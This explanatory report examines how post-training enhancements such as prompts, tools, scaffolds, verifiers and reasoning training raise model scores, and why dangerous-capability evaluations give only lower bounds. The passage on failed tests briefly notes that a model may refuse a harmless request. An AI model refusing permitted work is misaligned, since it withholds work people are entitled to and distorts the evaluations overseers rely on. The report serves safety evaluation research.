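# Post-training enhancements and the AI capabilities that first evaluations miss

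## What does a capability score leave out?

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves an AI model's performance after its main training run. Enhancements range from a better-worded question to software that lets a model run programs and read the results. They complicate testing because a test measures a model together with whatever enhancements the tester supplied, and the same model may do far better with different ones.

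In an early example, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, on arithmetic word problems (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*). The model got 17.7% of the MultiArith problem set right. When the researchers began its answer with "Let's think step by step", the same model, without any retraining, got 78.7% right. On GSM8K, a harder set, adding that sentence raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

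The sentence worked by making the model write out intermediate steps. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the written steps help determine the answer. Kojima and colleagues ran the model twice per question, first to get the reasoning and then, with that reasoning added to the prompt, to get a final number. They also tested whether any extra words would work as well. The model scored between 45.7% and 78.7% with phrases that encouraged reasoning, but slightly below the original 17.7% with irrelevant ones, such as a remark about the beautiful day. The sentence didn't help small models, and text-davinci-002 did a little worse with it on a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense.

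Developers now fine-tune models to reason in steps, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and reasoning models do so without being asked. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) even cites results on cognitive psychology tasks in which step-by-step prompts lowered these models' scores. The instruction to reason step by step has lost most of its value, but newer techniques keep producing similar gains.

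### How developers build and test a model

A large language model begins with pre-training. The developer's computers process an enormous quantity of text and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, and it accounts for much of the expense. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about $50 million for the computing behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

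Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or act as an agent. Developers teach it to do these things through fine-tuning, which is further training with much less data or computing than pre-training. (The model in the arithmetic example had already had some fine-tuning.) Developers often call this stage "post-training". "Post-training enhancement" is a broader term that also covers what users, evaluators and other companies do with a model after its release.

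Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computing that a model uses while working on a task. It grows with the number of tokens that the model reads and writes. An agent uses a lot of it because it works in a loop, running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. To do this, the model needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and the loop. *PostTrainBench* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the model processes the context, makes plans and picks tools, while the scaffold manages the loop, handles permissions and compresses the record of earlier steps.

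Evaluators compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model solved.

### The kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues reviewed the techniques known in 2023 and sorted them into five types:

- Tools let the model hand part of a task to other software, such as a calculator, a search engine or a web browser, and use what comes back.
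- Prompting changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding a few solved examples or a request to reason in steps.
- Scaffolding splits a task into parts, stores notes, and passes text between copies of the model, so that the system can try something, fail and revise.
- Choice among candidate solutions has the model answer the same question many times, after which a majority vote or a verifier (a program, model or person that checks which answer is right) picks the one to submit.
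- Data enhancements give the model better material for fine-tuning, such as carefully cleaned scientific text, explanations written by a larger model, or its own solutions that passed an automatic check.

A sixth kind of enhancement, a larger inference budget, has become important since. It lets the model work longer, so that it can explore, check its work and start again. Evaluators set this with a token budget, which limits how much text the model may process on one task before the test stops. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly ten to a thousand times what benchmarks normally allow. They counted everything the model read and wrote, as well as its reasoning. A run that long exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the scaffold replaced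 the earlier steps with a summary written by the model. The model could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit another.

These types of enhancement overlap. WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021, gave GPT-3 a tool, a web browser. Its developers taught the model to use the browser by fine-tuning it on about 6,200 human demonstrations, and in some tests they also generated several answers and submitted the one that a second model rated highest. Fine-tuning is the awkward case because it changes the model's weights and may teach a new ability as well as bring out one the model already had.

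All the types of enhancement take little compute compared with pre-training. In the 2023 review, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The extra compute needed to run the enhanced model varied more, from none to a hundred times the usual amount or higher. Davidson and colleagues expressed the benefits as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. They also pointed out that a great many organisations can obtain these benefits by writing a scaffold for a frontier model, though very few can pre-train one.

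### One model, many scores

A score describes a model together with its test conditions. The arithmetic experiment shows this with a single set of weights. The results below are for text-davinci-002 under four ways of asking.

| What the model received | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
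| Eight solved examples with the reasoning written out | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Smaller details also affect the score. When Kojima and colleagues changed only the phrase that drew out the final answer, the MultiArith score for the question alone rose from 17.7% to 22.7%.

An agent's score also depends on its tools, its scaffold, how many tokens and attempts it gets, and whether it is told that an answer was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues varied this feedback. In one condition, the system told the model only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it told the model whether the answer was right, and the model could keep trying until it succeeded or ran out of tokens. Both tests are reasonable, but they correspond to different uses. A programmer's agent can often run the code to see whether it works, while an assistant that advises a doctor rarely gets an immediate verdict on its advice.

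A little notation helps here. Let *s*(*c*) be the score that a model gets under conditions *c*, and let *c*₀ be the conditions that an evaluator actually used. The best score that enhancements could get from the same model is the maximum of *s*(*c*) over all the conditions one is willing to allow. Headroom is the difference:

headroom = max *s*(*c*) − *s*(*c*₀)

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance, that is, to bring *c*₀ close to the maximum. The measured score is only a lower bound on that maximum, because nobody can try every possible condition. For text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, with the bare question as the starting point, the headroom was therefore at least 75.3 points (93.0 minus 17.7). *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a closely related quantity the elicitation gap.

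A capability score depends heavily on the conditions one is willing to allow. A prompt that contained the answers would lift any score to 100% and show nothing about the model. Real cases are less extreme. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones, which then performed much closer to the strong models' level on puzzles about what people believe and intend. But the strong model had already worked out the structure of the task and written it into the scaffold. Whether to credit the weaker model with the resulting score depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The score should probably count when assessing the risk of misuse, if the people who might misuse the model could get such a scaffold, but probably not when comparing how well two models reason.

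### Why a failed test shows less than a passed one

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task under some set of conditions, but showing that it cannot would require ruling out success with every prompt, tool, scaffold and budget, including those that nobody has tried yet. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

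The main illustration comes from computer security. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it had several, so the first score was far below what the model could do.

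More recent warnings concern token budgets. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats a model's capability as a curve of its score against the number of tokens it may use. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. Longer tasks also tend to need more tokens, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, and a failure there may mean only that the budget was too small. A model can also fail because a bug cuts off the end of the instructions, because it refuses a harmless request, or because it puts a correct answer in the wrong format.

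A pass can also mislead if the model saw the answers during training or guessed correctly by luck. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a pass supports predictions mainly about similar questions. On work outside the test, the model may do better or worse than its score suggests.

If capable evaluators try many techniques and the score stays flat, that is some evidence of a real limit, and stronger evidence the harder they tried, but it is not proof. A curve can flatten because of a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has reached a model's best. For misuse by people, they accept a weaker standard, under which evaluators need only be better at elicitation than the likely attackers. This is possible in principle, but they doubt that current evaluations achieve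 it.

### Why an ability may not show

An ability can be absent from a model's test results for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A capability score may leave out gains from techniques that others already knew but the evaluator didn't use. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored around 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix. That score came from a simple scaffold used for every model, while the best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.2%. The paper reports both figures and presents the lower one as a deliberately conservative estimate. Part of the difference came from tailoring scaffolds to this benchmark, since the leading ones tended to include separate prompts for locating the bug, writing test cases and trying again.

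The choice of scaffold still matters for newer models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models under three scaffolds on questions that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures. The accuracy of GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points. The simplest scaffold had a different browsing tool from the other two, so its design may not explain the whole gap. Still, the more capable models depended more on their scaffolds, contrary to Starace's prediction. *AI4AI at Test-Time*, by contrast, found less headroom in stronger models. The two findings may be compatible, because a stronger model leaves fewer errors to correct on a given set of tasks, but harder tasks widen the gap again.

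Alternatively, the technique may not have existed when the model was first evaluated. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and in 2022 Kojima and colleagues found that the step-by-step sentence sharply improved its largest version's arithmetic too. An evaluator in 2020 could have typed the same words, but no published result suggested trying them. Even here, the line between unknown techniques and known but unused ones is blurred, because other researchers had described a similar prompt in 2021 without measuring its effect across a range of tasks.

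Finally, evaluators may not have tested for the ability. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that was also trained on genetic data and could therefore spot biological threats that human experts would miss. The experts would not have written a test for a threat they had not thought of.

This report covers techniques that evaluators left out and techniques that did not yet exist when they tested the model. In both cases the model has a recorded score, and one can ask how much higher it could score with those techniques. That comparison isn't possible for an ability nobody tested, because there is no score to correct.

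## How much extra training would match the gains?

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks. Ten more points on competition mathematics may take a much bigger improvement than ten more on a general-knowledge quiz, and some tests don't use percentages at all. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into training compute. The conversion relies on scaling laws, the fairly regular relationships observed between a model's training compute and its performance.

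### The calculation

Calculating the compute-equivalent gain takes four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute *C* and measure its performance *p* without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model with the same training compute *C* plus the enhancement.
3. Find the training compute *C′* that a model would need to reach *p*\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

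If the plain model would need five times the compute to catch up, the gain is 5. A gain of 1 means the enhancement had no effect, and a gain below 1 means it made performance worse. The definition assumes compute-optimal training, in which the developer splits the compute between a larger model and more training text to get the best performance. Otherwise *C′* would partly reflect how inefficient the training was.

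Step 3 is expensive to do properly, because it requires training larger and larger models until one reaches *p*\*. Davidson and colleagues relied on published papers rather than running experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. If the larger model took 20 times the compute to train and still scored lower, a plain model would need more than 20 times the compute to catch up. The gain is then above 20, but the comparison doesn't show how far above, which is why many of their estimates are lower bounds.

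When the two models scored almost the same, the ratio of their training compute was a rough estimate of the gain. When a paper had tested at least three sizes of plain model, the researchers could also fit a curve through the scores and read *C′* off it. They estimated compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, a standard approximation. For two models trained on the same amount of text, the compute ratio is therefore the ratio of their sizes.

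### Three cases from the 2023 review

In 2021 OpenAI researchers trained a verifier for GSM8K, the harder set of arithmetic word problems from the previous section. A GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of it to predict which solutions were right. At test time the original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, the verifier rated them, and the system submitted the one with the highest rating. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion weights did better than a model with 175 billion that had only ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

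Fine-tuning the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute. But answering a question took about 200 times the usual amount, because the system wrote 100 solutions and rated them all. That is still roughly eight times the compute the 175B model uses for a single answer (200 divided by 26). This may be worthwhile for a few hard questions, but a company with millions of users might prefer to train the larger model.

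A later OpenAI project improved the verifier. The earlier kind learned only from whether a solution's final answer was right, so it could learn to approve bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. The new one learned from people's judgements of every step in the reasoning. This process-based feedback raised accuracy on competition mathematics by about 8 percentage points over the earlier kind.

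To convert the 8 points into compute, Davidson and colleagues compared the smaller model with one that had about 200 times the pre-training compute. With the earlier kind of verifier, the larger model scored 72% and the smaller one 52%, so 200 times the compute added 20 points. The conversion assumes a log-linear relationship, in which multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. An 8-point gain is then equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. The extra fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the training compute, but people also had to label 800,000 reasoning steps. At five seconds each, that is more than a thousand hours of work, which the compute figures don't include.

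The third case, Toolformer, shows how much the gain can depend on the task. Toolformer is a model of under 7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. On a set of question-answering benchmarks, it beat a different model trained with about 7 times its compute. On translation, it showed no significant improvement, even with its translator. The gain was therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by anywhere from 1 (no gain) to more than 20.

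### The overall picture in 2023

Most of the enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The cost of fine-tuning was generally low, while the cost of inference varied much more.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to above 26 | None | 5 to 50 |
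| Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 |
| Toolformer | 1 to above 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Above 26 (arithmetic word problems) | 0.05% | 200 |
| Process-based feedback for a verifier | About 8 (competition mathematics) | 0.001% | 1 |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Above 10 (programming) | None | 80 |
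| Orca, a small model fine-tuned on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Minerva, a model fine-tuned on cleaned scientific text | About 5 (science), above 67 (mathematics) | 10% | 1 |

Enhancements with larger gains tended to use more resources, either for fine-tuning or for inference. The inference multiple for process-based feedback is only 1 because the baseline already used a verifier.

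### How far to trust the estimates

The figure of about 9 for step-by-step reasoning comes from Google's PaLM models. On two sets of word problems, the technique improved the 62B model more than scaling up to 540B parameters did. But every PaLM model was trained on the same 780 billion tokens, which was too few for the largest. With more text, the 540B model would have done better and the technique's gain would have been worth less extra training, so this alone makes 9 an overestimate.

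Davidson and colleagues checked this in an appendix, using another developer's models that had probably been trained on more suitable amounts of text. On seven of eight datasets, step-by-step reasoning improved scores as much as multiplying training compute by between 1.2 and 2. Some of the fall may be due to the tasks, which involved less mathematics. On the eighth dataset, a set of algebra problems, the technique raised the 175B model's score by more than 10 points, but the calculation gave 0.05, which would normally mean that the technique had done great harm. That figure is meaningless here because the 175B model had scored worse than the 52B model without the technique, so the fitted line sloped downwards.

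Comparisons between different model families are noisier, because the models differ in design and training data as well as compute. Two of the 13 estimates, including Orca's, rely on such comparisons. Orca was compared with ChatGPT, whose training compute OpenAI had not published. ChatGPT's compute was plausibly 4 to 24 times Orca's, and the estimate of 10 is roughly the middle of that range.

Selective reporting probably pushes the estimates up. People who invent a technique have reason to test it where it works best, and to compare it with a larger model when the result is flattering. Davidson and colleagues also kept the highest gain when a benchmark had several usable comparisons, unless they had a specific reason to reject it. That is sensible for a lower bound if the scores are exact, but with noisy scores it favours results that are high by chance.

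The measure is undefined for some tasks. Voyager, a scaffold from 2023, had GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft by writing and saving small programs. A bare language model can't act in the game, so no amount of extra training would match Voyager's performance, and *C′* doesn't exist. Several scaffolds in the review have no estimate, either for this reason or because there was too little data. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing scaffolds with one another, but that doesn't measure the benefit of using a scaffold over using none.

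#### How Minerva's gain reached 1,200,000

A very high gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular benchmark. Google made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers, which it cleaned in a way that kept the mathematical notation intact. On MATH, a set of competition problems, an 8B Minerva model beat the 540B PaLM model, so the gain was above 67. Davidson and colleagues fitted a log-linear curve to get an exact figure, which was 1,700 for the fine-tuning alone and 1,200,000 when Minerva also took a majority vote among many answers. On GSM8K, the same method gave corresponding gains of 5 and 6.

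A number like 1,200,000 can arise from a simple formula. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds *b* points to a plain model's score, and that an enhancement adds *d* points. The gain is then 10^(*d*/*b*). If *d* is 30 and *b* is 5, the gain is a million, but if *b* is 6, the gain is only 100,000. A one-point error in the slope therefore changes the answer by a factor of ten, and the slope is often estimated from two or three models. Scores also often rise slowly at first and then quickly, and a line fitted to the slow part greatly exaggerates how much compute a plain model would need. Davidson and colleagues regarded some of these estimates as implausible and took them as a sign that the log-linear model was wrong. The bound of 67 is safer because it doesn't depend on a fitted line.

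Researchers who train their own series of models can estimate the gain more precisely. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports how repeating parts of the training data affects the loss, *L*, which is the model's average error in predicting text. The fitted scaling law gives the compute needed to reach a given loss as (*K*/(*L* − *E*))^(1/γ), where *K* and *E* are constants and γ is about 0.32. An error of 1% in *L* − *E* changes the estimated gain by only about 3%. In the worst case for a 344-million-weight model, repetition produced a gain of about 0.67, equivalent to wasting a third of the training compute. But this precision applies to loss, and benchmark scores follow much less regular curves.

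#### The gain changes with the size of the model

The step-by-step sentence helped only large models, so no single number can describe its value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses such gains as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). A developer with the better method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match what the older method achieves with *C*. The paper's experiments compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer's advantage in those experiments grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

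These are changes to pre-training, but the same problem affects enhancements. Davidson and colleagues measured each gain at the model size used in the original paper and chose not to extrapolate. They also pointed out that the gain could equally be defined as the compute an enhanced model saves at the same performance. The two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at every size.

### Why the gains don't multiply

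Multiplying the gains of several techniques does not give a reliable estimate of their combined effect. For solved examples (above 26), a verifier (above 26) and step-by-step reasoning (about 9), the product is more than 6,000 times the training compute. But those figures come from different benchmarks, and on any one task the techniques may correct the same mistakes. If writing out the reasoning already prevents most slips in arithmetic, a verifier has fewer wrong answers to reject.

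Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns but found too few papers to measure them. The best example in their review is AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion weights, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six steps lowered the score slightly. Together, the six techniques improved the model only about as much as using six times the training compute would have.

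The review's largest lower bound, 3,900, comes from multiplying two gains in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations improved the model as much as using more than 30 times the training compute would have, and further training on human preferences added a gain equivalent to more than 130 times the compute. Because the second gain was measured on top of the first, multiplying them doesn't count the same improvement twice, but it assumes that the demonstrations would have helped just as much in a model 130 times larger. Both gains were measured by the share of answers that human judges preferred, which is exactly what the second stage of training aims to raise. On many ordinary language benchmarks, InstructGPT improved little or not at all.

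Nobody knew in 2023 whether there is a limit to how much combined enhancements can improve a model. Knowing that limit would help set the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues propose, in which protective measures take effect before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level.

### Reasoning models on the same scale

All these estimates concern GPT-4 and earlier models. The biggest change since then has been the reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the benefit in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute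 of OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much.

They repeated this with other benchmarks and models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assumed was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. That is similar to many of the 2023 gains, but it applies much more widely. In Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks, only about a tenth of those with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement, including one that tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken.

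The reasoning models achieved a gain of 10 with probably less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from, but they also write much longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off, and turning it on multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to training and half to the longer thinking. The philosopher Toby Ord reworked their data in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025) to compare the two models at equal output length.

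| Benchmark | Gain at equal output length | Further gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's shares depend on a straight line through a few points for one pair of models, and he accepts that a curve would fit the last row better. Still, most of the benefit required extra compute on every question, much as it did with the 2021 verifier. The training mattered because it taught the model to make good use of an answer up to 30 times longer.

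#### A controlled comparison

Davidson and colleagues had asked for controlled experiments within one family of models, and Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) came close in *Scale or Reason?*. They fine-tuned five sizes of the same base model, from 0.5B to 14B, on two sets of answers that a single larger model gave to the same questions. Only one set included the larger model's reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, a 3B model trained on the answers with reasoning scored 55.4%, slightly above a 14B model trained on the answers without it. If both base models had been trained on the same amount of text, the 2023 method would give a gain of more than 4.

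Reasoning had less of an advantage when Boizard and colleagues compared models with equal compute budgets. The answers with reasoning were 5 to 20 times longer, so training on them and generating them both took more compute. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B model without reasoning matched the 3B model with reasoning and needed only a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and mainly for models of 7B and above. The budgets covered fine-tuning and inference but not the pre-training of the base models. This comparison is therefore the right one for a developer who can download a larger base model for free, and in that case reasoning is often the less efficient use of compute. The compute-equivalent gain is still the better guide if the developer would have to pre-train the larger model.

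### When the enhancement becomes a large part of training

In the 2023 review, the compute used for an enhancement hardly affected the calculation, because fine-tuning needed so little. Reinforcement learning has changed that. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that the reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, an early Chinese reasoning model, took about 6 × 10^23 operations, or 20% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which the reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 used about as much compute as pre-training. When the two are equal, total training compute doubles, so a gain of 10 becomes a net advantage of 5.

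In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord also estimated how much of one kind of compute it takes to match another. From OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, he concluded that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises scores about as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Other researchers had earlier estimated that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute matches a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute. Together, these estimates imply that reinforcement learning compute must grow 1,000,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute.

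Developers could afford growth on that scale at first because they had started by spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in that spending raises total training costs from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

These exchange rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts and that the slopes rest on a few points. In one published comparison, at much smaller scale, a better reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of a common one. Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. There is no exchange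 rate for those tasks, just as there is no compute-equivalent gain for a bare model playing Minecraft.

The value of reinforcement learning also depends on the pre-training before it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could train many models and check every move. They pre-trained models of up to a billion weights on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a roughly constant amount to a model's score. That amount was larger for models with more pre-training, growing roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. They found the same pattern in a billion-weight language model trained on mathematics.

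So reasoning training doesn't multiply a model's training compute by a fixed number such as 10. For the 20-million-weight chess model, the share of the budget best spent on reinforcement learning also rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. These models are tiny by current standards, and the percentages may not carry over to frontier models.

### How fast the gains are growing

A gain measured once doesn't show how quickly enhancements are improving. Epoch AI's 2026 survey of the evidence lists only one yearly rate for post-training alone, a threefold increase in effective compute. It comes from Anthropic's safety policy, which calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the estimate "purported" but notes that including it would raise one projected growth rate from 25-fold to 75-fold a year.

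Estimates that combine post-training with other improvements are higher, and vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 16 to 60 each year. Epoch AI's survey gives a guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. These totals include gains from better pre-training data and from small models that learn from larger ones. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to work out how much of the total comes from enhancements.

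## How much do prompts, tools and scaffolds still add?

Models once had to be prompted to work step by step, but reasoning training has made them do it unasked. Scaffolds, the software that makes a model plan, take notes and check its work, could likewise add less if models already do these things. Recent evidence is mixed. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, found in February 2026 that two elaborate commercial scaffolds did no better than its own simpler ones. Seven months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% under one scaffold and 99.9% under another.

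### How an agent scaffold works

A scaffold runs a model in a loop. At each step, it sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of the work so far. The model returns an action, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the output to the record.

ReAct is little more than this loop. The model can write reasoning before each action, but the action takes effect as soon as the model writes it, so the model can correct a mistake only afterwards.

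Triframe, which METR first built for OpenAI's o1-preview, adds three stages before every action. One call to the model produces advice on strategy, several parallel calls propose actions, and further parallel calls compare and rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. Each step therefore takes many calls instead of one, but the scaffold can reject a bad command before it does any damage.

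Commercial scaffolds are fairly similar to ReAct. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents, which are separate copies of itself that search the code or plan the next steps. Both give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has also optimised its scaffold for its own models.

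A scaffold's design also determines what the model remembers, because between calls a model retains only what the scaffold or the developer's service passes back to it. When the record grows too long, the scaffold can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary (compaction). It can also keep or discard the private reasoning that the model wrote before each action. These settings account for some of the largest differences described below.

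### GPT-4 in METR's 2024 study

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how much more capable a model might become after a safety evaluation if someone made a modest effort to improve it. That person could be the developer, working before the next round of tests, or someone who had stolen the weights. The researchers put together 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 groups. Some involved repairing a faulty server or building a small web service, but question-answering and estimation accounted for more than half of the weighting. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had levelled off by that limit.

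METR first kept a simple scaffold fixed and changed the version of GPT-4 inside it. The base model completed 5% of the tasks, even with examples of agent behaviour in its prompt, while the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed 30%. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

The researchers then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold. They switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls, and added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. Finally, they had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a reward model to pick one. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4 they had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

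METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. The popular open-source agent AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the LangChain software library both did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold when using the same model.

The study's design may have exaggerated the gains. METR chose tasks that it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for these agents, and it kept some groups of tasks only if an agent running GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. A wider range would have included many tasks that were too easy or too hard for every agent, so the differences would have been smaller. The researchers also spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt. With more work, the base model would probably have scored above 5%, which would shrink the gain from OpenAI's post-training.

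Other features of METR's study may have led it to underestimate how much enhancement can add. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 on tasks like METR's, so there may be more room for improvement on dangerous tasks that the company hadn't optimised for. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's commercial service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations. METR had also tuned its scaffold for GPT-4 and then reused it for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which probably exaggerated the gap between the two models and made the gains from enhancement look too small by comparison.

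METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain. Reasoning models released later that year supported that expectation, though developers achieved much of the improvement through training and longer thinking rather than better scaffolds.

### Commercial scaffolds against simpler ones

METR is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would take, that it can complete with a given probability, such as 50%. METR mostly measures time horizons with the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe. Sceptics had asked whether Claude Code and Codex would give much longer horizons, since their developers had put so much work into them.

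METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the results with its existing measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Preliminary results suggested that, of METR's two scaffolds, ReAct was better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe was better for GPT-5, so using them made for a fair comparison with the commercial products.

METR tested the differences with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random samples of the results to show how easily a different mix of tasks could have changed the outcome. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what you would expect if neither were better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably better if anything, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

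The transcripts suggest why the products had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report that offered further help, although no user was there to read it. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several other runs, it used most of its limited queries on a script that never printed the results. People who use these products usually check on the work and would catch such mistakes, but METR's tasks provide no human help.

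The token budget does not seem to explain this result. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at that point, but the time horizon barely changed when METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens.

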